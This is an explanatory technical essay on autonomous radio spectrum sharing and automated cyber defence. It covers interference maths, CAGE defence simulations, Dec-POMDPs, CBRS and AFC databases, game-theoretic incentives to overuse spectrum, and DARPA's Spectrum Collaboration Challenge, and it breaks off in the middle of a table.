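# Autonomous agents that share radio spectrum and coordinate cyber defence

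## Radio interference, software flaws and the need for agents to coordinate

In autonomous spectrum sharing and autonomous cyber defence, software makes decisions that people used to make. In spectrum sharing, radios choose which frequencies to use and when, so that networks with different owners can use the same part of the radio spectrum. In cyber defence, programs search other programs for flaws, write repairs, and watch running networks for intruders. In both fields, one agent's result depends on what the others do. A frequency is clear only while other nearby radios stay off it, and an intruder removed from one machine can return from another that is still compromised.

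### Radio and interference

A transmitter sends out an electromagnetic wave, whose frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second, measured in hertz (a megahertz, MHz, is a million hertz). A signal that carries information spreads over a range of frequencies, and the width of that range is its bandwidth. Regulators divide the spectrum into bands, and bands into channels. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which briefs the US Congress, lists "finite" first among the properties that distinguish spectrum from other resources. Nearly all the usable spectrum in the United States is already allocated, according to *Spectrum Management*, a page by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

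Transmit power decides how far a signal carries, and also how far away it causes trouble. Interference, as ITU's *Radio Interference* defines it (the ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that keeps the world's radio rules), is the effect of unwanted energy on reception: poorer performance, a misread signal, or the loss of information that the receiver could otherwise have extracted. A formula that goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 gives the size of the loss. If receivers treat interference as extra noise, link $i$ can carry at most

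$$C_i = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{ii}\,p_i}{N + \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ji}\,p_j}\right)$$

bits per second, where $B$ is the bandwidth, $p_i$ the power of transmitter $i$, $g_{ji}$ the fraction of transmitter $j$'s power that arrives at receiver $i$, and $N$ the background noise. Take a 10 MHz channel with 1 unit of noise and a wanted signal that arrives at 15 units. The ceiling is 40 megabits per second. Now let a neighbour's signal arrive on the same channel at 4 units, and the ceiling drops to 20.

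The ITU's rules tolerate some interference but forbid harmful interference, which endangers safety services such as radionavigation, or "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" a service that follows the rules. *The Untold History of Harmful Interference* (2025) records that some technical experts, frustrated with the definition, have proposed other ways to define or quantify interference, while regulators and others defend its flexibility. The dispute matters for autonomous radios because a program needs a threshold or a price, and the word "seriously" provides neither. Receivers can also contribute to the problem. Some cannot reject signals from neighbouring bands, as GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024) reports, so a newcomer that keeps to its own channel can still cause interference in a neighbouring band.

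In older radios, the circuitry largely fixed the frequency range and the type of signal. A software-defined radio lets software set or change them, along with the output power. ITU's *Definitions of Software Defined Radio (SDR) and Cognitive Radio System (CRS)* (2009) uses "cognitive radio system" for a radio that also gathers knowledge of its surroundings and of the policies in force, adjusts itself to meet set objectives, and learns from the results. Such equipment makes dynamic spectrum access possible, in which radios choose frequencies according to current use instead of keeping a fixed assignment. Radios that share spectrum this way usually must not disturb incumbents, which are existing users such as radars.

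### Flaws, proofs and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose a program receives messages that begin by stating their own length, and copies that many bytes into a space in memory that holds 64. A message of 200 bytes overruns the space and overwrites whatever lies beside it, and an attacker who picks the extra bytes well may get the program to run commands of the attacker's choosing. The 200-byte message is itself a proof of vulnerability: an input that triggers the flaw, so that anyone can rerun it and see that the flaw is real. (Tools that only read the code tend to raise alarms about flaws that no input can reach.)

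Fuzzing is a standard automatic way to find such inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, often valid ones with a few bytes changed at random, and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and build further inputs from those that reached new code. Random changes are unlikely to pass some checks. For example, if a program continues processing an input only after finding a particular eight-byte value, a random guess at that value has a one in $2^{64}$ (about 18 billion billion) chance of being right.

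A patch is a change that removes the flaw and should leave the program's functions intact. Here, one line that rejects any length above 64 would be enough. Deleting the whole message handler would also stop the proof of vulnerability from working, but it would make the program useless. A tester therefore has to run the program's ordinary tests as well as the proof. Even a patch that passes both may leave another route to the same flaw. A system that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help is called a cyber reasoning system.

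Some intruders get in anyway, so a network also needs defending while it runs. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated case from the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for automatic defenders. The attacker finds machines and then the services they run, exploits a flaw in one, gains root access (full administrative control), and finally disrupts the server that operations depend on. The defender can choose from a few actions. Monitor scans the whole network in outline, Analyse examines one machine closely, and decoy services slow the attacker down. Remove throws the attacker off a machine, but fails once the attacker has root access. Restore works even then, but disrupts whatever the machine was doing.

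### The decision problem in symbols

An agent, in this literature, is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that picks the action from what it has observed so far, whether a person wrote the rule or the agent learned it. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a good policy collects as much of it as possible over time. In the network that Kiely and colleagues describe, the defender's reward at each step is

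$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,m$$

where $h$ and $s$ count the user machines and servers on which the attacker has root, $r$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The $-1$ is there because the attacker starts with one machine that the defender can never win back.) On these terms alone, restoring a user machine takes ten steps to pay for itself, and restoring a server takes one. Restoring a machine that was clean all along costs a point and gains nothing, so the defender has to weigh each alarm.

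The usual model for several agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) defines it in much this way. The world is in a state $s$ from a set $S$. Agents $1$ to $n$ each choose an action, forming the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Each agent receives a private observation $o^i$, with joint probability $O(o^1, \dots, o^n \mid a, s')$, and the team shares one reward $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the joint action.

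Agent $i$ has only its own history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions to go on. The joint policy is therefore a product, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes as

$$\pi(a_t \mid \tau_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)$$

and most of the difficulty sits in that line: no factor on the right contains another agent's history. The agents' task is to find the product with the highest expected total reward.

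*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026) puts several radars into one 100 MHz band with no link between them. In CAGE Challenge 4, a network defence problem, a team guards a larger simulated network. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) both treat the challenge as a Dec-POMDP, and the second paper also gives the size of the messages between defenders.

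| Element | Radars in one band | Defenders of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Several radars | Five defenders, each with one to three of seven zones |
| State $s$ | All transmissions in the band, and the frequencies each radar has reserved | Which machines the attacker holds, which services work, the phase of the mission |
| Action $a^i$ | Centre frequency and bandwidth of the next pulse, every 204.8 microseconds | One of up to 242 commands, such as restoring a named machine or blocking traffic from a zone |
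| Observation $o^i$ | 1,024 slots of spectrum, each busy or free, with no sign of who is using them | Noisy alerts from the agent's own zones, and 8 bits from each of the other four |
| Reward | Each radar's own: clean bandwidth, less penalties for collisions and for changing frequency or bandwidth | One for the team: penalties for users' lost work, for the attacker's disruption and for each Restore |

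The agents' observations omit a lot of information. Each radar transmits for 10.24 microseconds and then listens for nineteen times as long, so its pulse is missing from 19 snapshots in 20, and the frequencies it needs look empty. Elliott and colleagues therefore count those frequencies as reserved during the listening period, penalise any radar that intrudes, and give each radar a stack of recent snapshots so that it can identify which frequencies are actually free. In CAGE 4, an alert disappears from view after the system reports it. The attacker can scan for services in one step with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or in three steps with a 25% chance. Because the defenders share one reward, a defender whose own zones are clean loses points for a break-in it cannot see, which makes it hard to learn from the score which of its own actions helped.

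Strictly, only the network example is a Dec-POMDP. Each radar maximises its own reward, so the radar example is usually called a partially observable stochastic game.

Exact solutions can be computed only for tiny cases, even when all the agents share a reward. Suppose an agent receives one of two possible observations before each move, has two actions, and plays for five steps. It can face 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories, so it has $2^{62}$ possible policies, and a pair of such agents has $2^{124}$, or about $2 \times 10^{37}$. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. The proof concerns worst cases and exact answers, so it does not rule out finding policies that are good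 but not optimal. Researchers look for these mainly with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and reward in an environment that they jointly change.

### Common, mixed and opposed interests

How hard it is for agents to cooperate depends on how much their payoffs rise together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a spectrum from pure common interest, where anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', to pure conflict, where it lowers them. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range in between.

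Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Two radars that each need only half the band will interfere with each other half the time if each chooses its half by coin toss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure miscoordination. It uses "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "collusion" for cases where agents cooperate when people do not want them to, for example in a market.

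Two links placed symmetrically on the 10 MHz channel from earlier form a mixed-motive game. Each can carry 20 megabits per second. If one doubles its power, its rate rises to about 28 and the other's falls to about 14. If both double their power, each gets about 21 but uses twice the energy. A designer can change such a game through the reward. Suppose one radar in the study by Elliott and colleagues already holds 50 of the 100 MHz. Ignoring smaller terms, a second radar can earn 50 by taking the free half or $50 - 50\alpha$ by spreading over the whole band, where $\alpha$ is the weight on collisions. Any positive $\alpha$ makes the free half the better choice, but at zero the second radar would lose nothing by interfering with the first. One team of researchers wrote the reward for every radar in the study, but rival companies would not have to penalise collisions in theirs.

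In adversarial settings, a jammer or an intruder gains when the others lose, but the conflict is rarely pure once a third party is present. CAGE 4 also simulates ordinary users, and a defender that blocks a zone's traffic to stop the attacker also stops those users from working. Singh and colleagues therefore class its rewards as general-sum, meaning that one side's losses need not equal the other's gains. The attacker in CAGE 4 is also simpler than a real one, because it chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) lists these probabilities. For instance, when the standard attacker has root on a machine whose subnet it has already scanned, it is equally likely to disrupt operations or to degrade services. These probabilities can be included directly in $P(s' \mid s, a)$, so the defenders can treat the attacker as part of the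 environment. An attacker who studied the defenders and adapted would violate that assumption.

### How the two problems compare

Spectrum sharing and cyber defence both hand decisions to machines because people are too slow. A radar that chooses every 204.8 microseconds makes nearly 4,900 choices a second. Rice and colleagues describe intrusions that move across machines in minutes, which a person could follow if most of the alerts weren't noise. Companies already use playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine without human involvement. But Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

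Divided ownership makes the lack of information worse. A phone company knows its own traffic and plans but not its rival's, and it cannot order the rival off a channel. In CAGE 4, the attacker keeps a permanent foothold in a contractor's network, where none of the five defenders can act. Hostile parties exploit such gaps in both fields. The ITU's rules ban jamming but leave enforcement to member states.

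Public contests have tested both kinds of system. In the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (2016 to 2019), competing teams built radio networks that had to share a band by negotiating at machine speed. *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes this contest. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), cyber reasoning systems had to find and repair software flaws automatically.

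The main difference between sharing spectrum and patching software is how long the effects last. A transmission uses spectrum only while it is on the air, although radars also need the frequency clear while they listen. Afterwards the frequency is fully available again, but nobody can store its unused minutes for later. Agents that share spectrum therefore have to divide it repeatedly, and one agent's share reduces what is left for the others. A patch stays in place, and a thousand other owners of the same program can copy it without taking anything from the first. Two systems that separately patch the same flaw have mostly wasted one system's effort, so for them coordination largely means dividing up the search for flaws and sharing the results. A radio that picks a bad frequency can leave it at the next pulse, although the data it ruined may be lost, while a bad patch persists and spreads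 by copying, as a good one does.

Defending a running network falls between managing radio interference and fixing a software flaw. A restored machine stays clean only until the attacker comes back through the same flaw, so the defenders have to keep acting, as radios sharing spectrum do, but only until somebody patches the flaw.

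## Sharing rules, central databases and the incentive to take too much spectrum

Rules for sharing a band differ mainly in who decides which radio transmits where. Under an exclusive licence, the licence holder decides. In an unlicensed band, each device decides for itself, usually after listening to the channel. Under a database scheme, a device requests permission from a central computer and transmits only on the terms it receives. Under all of these rules, a network can gain by using more than its share, but some rules make this much easier than others.

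### Exclusive licences

An exclusive licence gives one operator the sole right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. The operator's transmitters there interfere mostly with each other, so it suffers from the interference it causes and has good reason to plan around it. Rival operators interfere with each other only at the edges of their areas and channels.

Moving existing users out first can be slow and expensive. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum in the United States, plans to auction 160 MHz just above 3.98 GHz (a gigahertz, GHz, is 1,000 MHz) from 27 April 2027. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the satellite companies distributing video on those frequencies estimate their moving costs at $4.33 billion. SES, the largest of them, would have to build and launch seven satellites. The FCC aims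 to have mobile service in large markets only by late 2030. The move may still be worthwhile, because the auction is expected to raise $30 billion to $60 billion.

That approach makes less sense when the incumbent cannot easily move and needs the frequencies only in some places and times, as with a navy's radars. An exclusive licence also leaves frequencies idle wherever its holder isn't transmitting. In *An AI-based Incumbent Protection System for Collaborative Intelligent Radio Networks*, Camelo, Mennes and colleagues blame exclusive assignment for leaving most allocated spectrum underused while the bands people rely on daily are crowded.

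### Listening before transmitting

Anyone may transmit in an unlicensed band, such as those used by Wi-Fi, with approved equipment that keeps to limits on power and other technical rules. Before sending, a Wi-Fi device measures the energy on its channel. If the channel is busy, the device waits until it is quiet, then waits a further random number of short time slots, and sends if no other device has started in the meantime. Without the random wait, two devices waiting for the same transmission to finish would start together as soon as it ended. After a failed transmission, the device picks its next random wait from a wider range. Engineers call methods like this listen-before-talk.

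Listening before transmitting needs no planning or central equipment, but a device detects only the signals that reach its own antenna, while the interference it causes occurs at other receivers. Two transmitters on opposite sides of a hill can both detect a clear channel and then ruin each other's signals at a receiver on the top. Other devices also can't detect a satellite dish that only receives, because it transmits nothing.

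Listen-before-talk also depends on devices actually waiting. *Spectrum Sharing Between Wireless Networks* (Grokop and Tse, 2010) models two competing networks that each choose how often their users transmit, with users of the same network cooperating. In a simplified version, each network has one transmitter, the two cannot hear each other, and in any slot network 1 transmits with probability $p_1$ and network 2 with probability $p_2$. Network 1 gets through when it transmits and network 2 does not, which has probability $p_1(1-p_2)$. If both choose one half, each succeeds in a quarter of the slots. If network 1 then transmits in every slot, it succeeds in half of them and network 2 in none. Transmitting more often never lowers a network's own success rate, but if both transmit all the time, nothing gets through.

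Wi-Fi mostly avoids this because manufacturers build the waiting rule into the equipment and regulators check equipment before it goes on sale. In October 2026, for example, the FCC's engineering office refused to authorise four TP-Link products after tentatively finding that they exceeded power limits, according to a Bloomberg report that SlashGear's *TP-Link's Wi-Fi 8 Routers Just Hit Another Major Roadblock In The US* summarises. A single check works less well for software-defined radios, because their owners can easily change how they behave by loading new software.

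Some Wi-Fi equipment also monitors for radar signals and leaves the channel when it detects one. Camelo and colleagues object that this method provides no incentive to protect the radar if the detection works badly.

### How the Citizens Broadband Radio Service grants permission

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 3550 to 3700 MHz in the United States, a band that naval radars also use. It is the main working example of spectrum sharing managed by a central database. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), as amended up to June 2026, ranks users in three tiers.

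| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they may use | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Federal radars, satellite earth stations, some older broadband licensees | Their existing frequencies | From both lower tiers |
| Priority Access | Holders of ten-year licences, each for 10 MHz in one county | 3550–3650 MHz | From the free tier and from other priority licensees |
| General Authorized Access | Any eligible user with certified equipment, free of licence fees | Whatever the higher tiers leave free in the whole band | None from each other |

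The band has fifteen 10 MHz channels. A county can have at most seven priority licences, leaving at least eight channels for the free tier where no incumbent needs them. One company can hold at most four of a county's priority licences. The FCC sold the priority licences in 2020 for $4.6 billion to a record 228 bidders, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*.

Unlike an exclusive licence, a priority licence protects only the area around base stations that are in use. The database draws a contour around each of these stations and keeps interference inside it below a limit. Free-tier users may use the channel outside the contours. The database stops protecting a base station that has not contacted it for seven days, so a company can't keep others off a channel by buying a licence and building nothing.

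The database is called a Spectrum Access System, or SAS. Private companies run several of them with the FCC's approval, and the rules require these companies to exchange data and calculate protection areas the same way. A base station gets on the air as follows.

1. The base station, or its installer, establishes its position to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically.
2. It registers with a SAS and supplies its position, antenna height, serial number, power class and the tier it wants.
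3. The SAS checks that the FCC has certified the model, works out which channels are free there and how much power would be safe, and sends back a grant.
4. The base station transmits within the grant. Phones and other user devices may transmit only while they can decode an authorisation signal from it.

Smaller base stations may radiate up to 1 watt in 10 MHz, and larger ones, which need professional installation, up to 50 watts.

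Some of the protection limits apply to combined power. For a protected satellite earth station, for instance, the SAS has to limit the total from all base stations on the same frequencies within 150 km. No base station could check this itself, because its own contribution may be harmless while the total depends on hundreds of others that it cannot detect. This is the best technical argument for a central database, which can add up the contributions from all of them.

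### How the database clears a channel for a radar

A separate network of sensors near the coast, which the rules call an environmental sensing capability, listens for radar signals and informs the SAS when it detects one. Non-governmental operators run the sensors. Ships do not normally report their positions to the database. Neither the sensors nor the SAS may connect to sensitive military databases or keep information about a ship's movements, which prevents anyone from using a commercial database to track the fleet.

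Once the sensors report a radar in an area, the SAS has 300 seconds to confirm that each affected base station has either gone silent or moved to another channel. A base station must comply within 60 seconds of receiving the instruction, and user devices must comply within 10 seconds of receiving it from their base station. That leaves the SAS roughly four minutes to decide which stations must stop or change channel and to send the instructions. The 300 seconds start when the sensors report the radar, so any delay in detecting it adds to the total response time.

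The 300-second limit suits an incumbent that arrives by sea, because a ship at 30 knots covers less than 5 km in that time. It would be useless among the learning radars that Elliott and colleagues simulate, because each radar would make almost 1.5 million frequency choices in 300 seconds.

### Who uses the band, and who wants to change it

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal use of spectrum, collected data from the SAS operators. Its report, *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024), counts 400,403 active base stations on 1 July 2024, 67.5% of them in rural areas. About half were in counties where a radar can displace them, and in 2023 those counties gained more new stations than the rest of the country (46,583 against 31,482). The risk of losing a channel at short notice evidently hasn't deterred investors, although these counts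 don't show how often radars displaced stations or how much interference the stations received.

Growth has since slowed, if counts from different bodies are comparable. NTIA recorded a gain of 78,058 stations in 2023. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Inside the CBRS Ecosystem* (2025) reports a gain of about 32,000 in the thirteen months to August 2025, bringing the total to about 432,500. *Industry Stats*, an undated page from the cable industry body NCTA, gives a total of more than 437,000.

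Most of these stations rely on the tier with the least protection. In July 2026, 96.3% of CBRS radios used the free tier, according to an analysis that Neenan (2026) covers in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*. (Many use a priority channel as well.)

Mobile carriers want the FCC to allow higher power in the band. An opponent quoted by Fierce Network points out that the carriers already hold exclusive high-power licences on both sides of it, and argues that they would gain at the expense of everyone else in the band. Two US senators, Lujan and Fischer (2026), asked the FCC to keep the present power levels to protect rural and tribal broadband and military readiness. So even when a database enforces power limits, users still compete for spectrum, partly by arguing to the regulator over what the limits should be.

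Central control also makes every station dependent on a database operator. Google, one of six companies with FCC approval to run a SAS, stopped taking new customers in June 2026 and will close its service on 10 June 2027, as Neenan (2026) reports in *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management*. Its customers need another SAS by then, because a base station may not transmit without one. Neenan's *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (2026) reports that Federated Wireless, a rival that could gain these customers, is urging them to plan early. Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies* describes how Federated is also adding AI models of signal propagation and interference to its channel assignments. So far, the claim that this fits more users into the band comes only from the company.

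### Automated frequency coordination at 6 GHz

Wi-Fi in the 6 GHz band uses a simpler kind of database. Many of the incumbents there are fixed microwave links, whose positions and frequencies regulators already have on record. An automated frequency coordination (AFC) system can therefore take a Wi-Fi access point's location, calculate how much of its signal nearby links would receive, and return a list of permitted frequencies and power levels. It needs no coastal sensors, because fixed links do not appear without notice. It also does not have to divide the band among Wi-Fi users, whose devices still share it by listening before they transmit.

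Regulators are extending the idea. The FCC (2026) has created a class of unlicensed 6 GHz devices that vary their power by location and may transmit in more places and at higher power than earlier rules allowed. Australia's regulator is consulting on AFC for standard-power Wi-Fi between 5925 and 6585 MHz, according to Telecompaper's *Australia consults on 6 GHz spectrum sharing framework for standard-power Wi-Fi*.

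The British plan is closer to CBRS. Ofcom, the UK regulator, will let Wi-Fi use 6585 to 7125 MHz without priority, and AFC will keep it off frequencies that future 6G mobile transmitters need, as Telecompaper's *UK moves ahead with AFC-driven upper 6 GHz Wi-Fi* explains. Between 6425 and 6585 MHz, low-power Wi-Fi gets priority. The AFC database has to leave room for a mobile network that nobody has built yet, so its records will need updating as mobile companies switch transmitters on.

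Demand for the 6 GHz band is growing. Bubley (2026), in *6GHz Wi-Fi update*, cites measurements by the testing company Ookla that show a six-fold rise in American Wi-Fi use of the band since 2024.

### Why two selfish networks waste a band

AFC and the free tier of CBRS both protect incumbents but leave the other users to work out sharing among themselves. Under the CBRS rules, free-tier operators of larger base stations must "make every effort to cooperate" in choosing frequencies. *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007) analyses what happens when each network maximises only its own data rate.

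In their model, a network is one transmitter and one receiver, with a fixed amount of power that it can distribute over the band in any way. In this example, two equal networks share a band, and the bandwidth and the noise are both set to 1. Each network has 100 units of power, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 100 when it spreads that power evenly over the whole band. A quarter of each transmitter's power reaches the other network's receiver (the cross-gain is 0.25). Shannon's formula, with interference again counted as noise, gives the rates in bits per second per hertz.

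Suppose the networks split the band in half. Each packs its 100 units into half the width, which doubles the power at each frequency to 200, and meets no interference:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 200) = 3.83$$

Now network A breaks the agreement while B keeps to it. In its own half, A faces only noise of 1. In B's half it faces $1 + 0.25 \times 200 = 51$. A's best response is to fill the quieter frequencies first, as water fills the deeper part of a basin, until signal, noise and interference add up to the same level everywhere. That happens with power of 125 in its own half and 75 in B's, since $1 + 125 = 51 + 75 = 126$. A's rate is

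$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{126}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{126}{51} = 4.14$$

B now receives interference of $0.25 \times 75 = 18.75$ in the only half it uses, and its rate falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{200}{19.75}\right) = 1.74$$

B does better if it spreads its power too. When each keeps responding to the other in this way, both end up spreading evenly over the whole band, with

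$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{100}{1 + 25}\right) = 2.28$$

| | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the split | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| A alone breaks it | 4.14 | 1.74 |
| Both spread | 2.28 | 2.28 |

So A breaks the split to gain 0.32, and both networks finish 1.55 below where they started. Spreading is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither network can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Etkin and colleagues prove that it is the only equilibrium whenever the cross-gains into each receiver total less than its direct gain, as they do here (0.25 against 1).

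More power does not help. With ten times as much, splitting would give each network 5.48 and spreading only 2.32, because interference grows along with the signal. Spreading does slightly better at very low power. With 1 unit each instead of 100, it gives 0.85 and splitting gives 0.79, because noise then matters more than interference from the neighbour. The waste is therefore worst where networks transmit at high power and are close together.

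### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Neighbouring networks usually interact repeatedly, which changes their incentives. Etkin and colleagues let the game repeat forever and weight the rate in round $t$ by $\delta^t$. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the next round relative to the current one. Each network keeps to the split as long as every network has done so. After any breach, it spreads its power over the whole band forever.

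A network that always keeps to the split averages 3.83. One that breaks it gets 4.14 for one round and 2.28 ever after. Keeping to the split is at least as good if

$$3.83 \ge (1-\delta)\,4.14 + \delta\,2.28, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{4.14 - 3.83}{4.14 - 2.28} \approx 0.17$$

This condition is easy to meet, since even a network that values the next round at only a fifth as much as the present one would cooperate. The threat is also credible, because once one network spreads its power, the other's best response is to spread its power too.

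The result rests on the strong assumption that, after every round, each network sees exactly what the other did. If a breach instead goes unnoticed until $k$ rounds have passed, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.17$, which requires a discount factor of about 0.84 for ten rounds and 0.98 for a hundred. Slow detection can therefore undo the agreement even between fairly patient networks, because the agreement depends on the weight a network gives to payoffs after it is caught.

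Detection that sometimes misses breaches can still deter them. With $\delta = 0.9$, an agent doesn't gain overall by breaking the split, even if the victim has only a one-in-forty chance of noticing in each round. False alarms do more harm. Fading or a passing third transmitter can look like a breach, and if that happens in 1% of rounds, a split under permanent punishment has only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred rounds. Etkin and colleagues recognise that punishing forever may be too strict when measurements contain errors, and suggest punishing for a fixed number of rounds. In this example, one round of punishment is enough if $\delta$ is at least 0.20, and the same false alarms would then spoil only about one round in a hundred.

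### Lies and unequal networks

The networks also need to agree on a fair split, which depends on signal strengths that each network measures at its own receiver and could misreport. Etkin and colleagues propose several checks. Transmitters send test signals at random power levels, and a receiver must report the total power it receives. A receiver that overstates a transmitter's signal strength will fail to decode a test message sent at the corresponding rate. Other checks compare the reported strengths with plausible positions on a map, or have a neighbour decode some of a network's traffic to measure its actual rate. The proof that networks don't benefit from cheating assumes a dense or large network, a shared control channel and some restrictions on the fairness goal or the signal strengths. Rival owners would have to cooperate quite closely to run these checks, which makes the scheme less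 appealing as a way to share spectrum without an authority.

Private information can cause harm even when nobody files a false report. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (2007) models a primary user who knows the signal strengths and a secondary user who does not. The primary user can bluff by building a reputation that keeps the secondary user out of the spectrum, which can be very inefficient. This is the paper's reason for supporting some regulatory protocol.

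Retaliation also fails to deter a network that it would barely harm. Suppose one network has ten times the power of the other, and each picks up the other's transmitter slightly better than its own. An equal split of the band would give the strong network 2.20 and the weak one 0.79. If both spread across the whole band, the strong one gets 2.53 and the weak one 0.12. The strong network therefore has no reason to accept less than about 61% of the band. The equal split becomes enforceable if the weak network's transmitter is close to the strong network's receiver, so that its signal arrives ten times as strongly as the wanted one per unit of power, and the gain in the other direction is halved. Spreading then gives the strong network only 0.93. A network's share thus depends on how much harm it can do, which is a poor basis for fairness. Across the cases that Etkin and colleagues plot at a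 signal-to-noise ratio of 10, one network loses up to half its fair rate without cooperation, although only in very lopsided situations.

Teng, Guo and Honig (2014), who study mobile operators in unlicensed bands, likewise model sharing as a repeated game. In *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum* they call for a credible punishment, a mechanism for reporting violations, or both, and note that these could be built into devices. CBRS already has much of what reporting requires. A SAS records where each base station is and what it may transmit, and can order it to report signal strength and error rates. But the free tier gives its users no protection from one another, so a station that crowds its neighbours while staying within its grant commits no punishable violation.

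## How competing radio networks cooperated in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

From 2016 to 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge to find out whether radio networks with different owners could share a band without a central database. Each team designed its own radio signals and the software that controlled when and where its radios transmitted. Nobody divided the band beforehand, but the networks could exchange short messages over a separate link. Users of the free tier of CBRS are in a similar position, but the contest also offered prize money, which gave every team a motive to take more than its share.

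### The emulator, the scenarios and the incumbents

Kurien (2018) reports in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that 30 teams started the competition. Nineteen qualified for the first trial event in December 2017, fifteen took part in the second a year later, and ten reached the final in Los Angeles on 23 October 2019.

The teams supplied only software, which they uploaded to Colosseum, an emulator that DARPA built for the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland. Colosseum has 128 software-defined radios with two antenna connections each. Cables carry every radio's signal to a bank of programmable chips, which calculate how much of it would reach each of the other radios, given their positions and the obstacles between them. Kurien's employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, wrote some of the scenarios by tracing the paths that radio waves would take through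 a site and adding random fading. Federated Wireless, which also runs a CBRS database, wrote the others. The emulator could repeat the same radio conditions for different line-ups of teams. Hill (2018) reports in *Jammers, wildfires and malls* that it ran about 400 matches in around five days for the 2018 event.

The largest matches put five networks of ten radios each into one band. In the "Alleys of Austin" scenario, each network represents a squad of nine soldiers and a drone moving through a Texas neighbourhood, and all the squads share 20 MHz. Other scenarios imitate a wildfire, with crews on the ground and tanker aircraft overhead, or a crowded outdoor shopping centre. RCR Wireless' *DARPA’s Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* describes a scenario from the final called the "trash compactor", in which the band shrank from 20 MHz to 10 MHz and then to 5 MHz.

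Some scenarios included an incumbent that the networks had to protect. A passive incumbent, such as a satellite ground station, regularly reported the interference level it measured and the maximum it could accept. This limit covered the combined interference from all the networks, so each team had to guess how much the others would reduce theirs. Purdue University's team lowered its power after each report of a violation, but stopped at 10 dB below normal (a tenth of its usual power) because it expected other teams to react more slowly. Purdue's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) reports that the team took part in several matches where interference stayed above the limit for long periods. Zylinium, a three-person start-up, silenced all its radios except for brief control messages until the violation ended.

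An active incumbent, such as a vehicle's radar, also transmitted. Zylinium's final report, Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), describes software that looked for a repeating pattern in the incumbent's interference reports, found a cycle (six seconds long in one match), and marked the tenths of a second in which transmitting was safe. Every Zylinium radio then followed that timetable. When the team ran five copies of its own network in the hardest scenario with an active incumbent, all five reached the score that DARPA required. Rival networks were less reliable. Shea's *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* includes a match in which another team's transmissions spoiled a radar's protection.

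DARPA also put jammers into some matches. In 2018, the teams learned of the jamming scenario weeks after submitting their final software.

### Points for traffic

Each network had to carry a set of traffic flows, such as voice calls, video streams and files, between its own radios. A flow earned points only after the network had delivered enough data quickly enough throughout a set number of seconds, called the hold time. It then earned points every second until the network missed the requirement, which restarted the hold time from zero.

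In *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, Shea and Wong list the flows for a later version of Alleys of Austin, in which each network's load grows over three stages.

| Flow | Requirement | Points per second, each | Flows in stages 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
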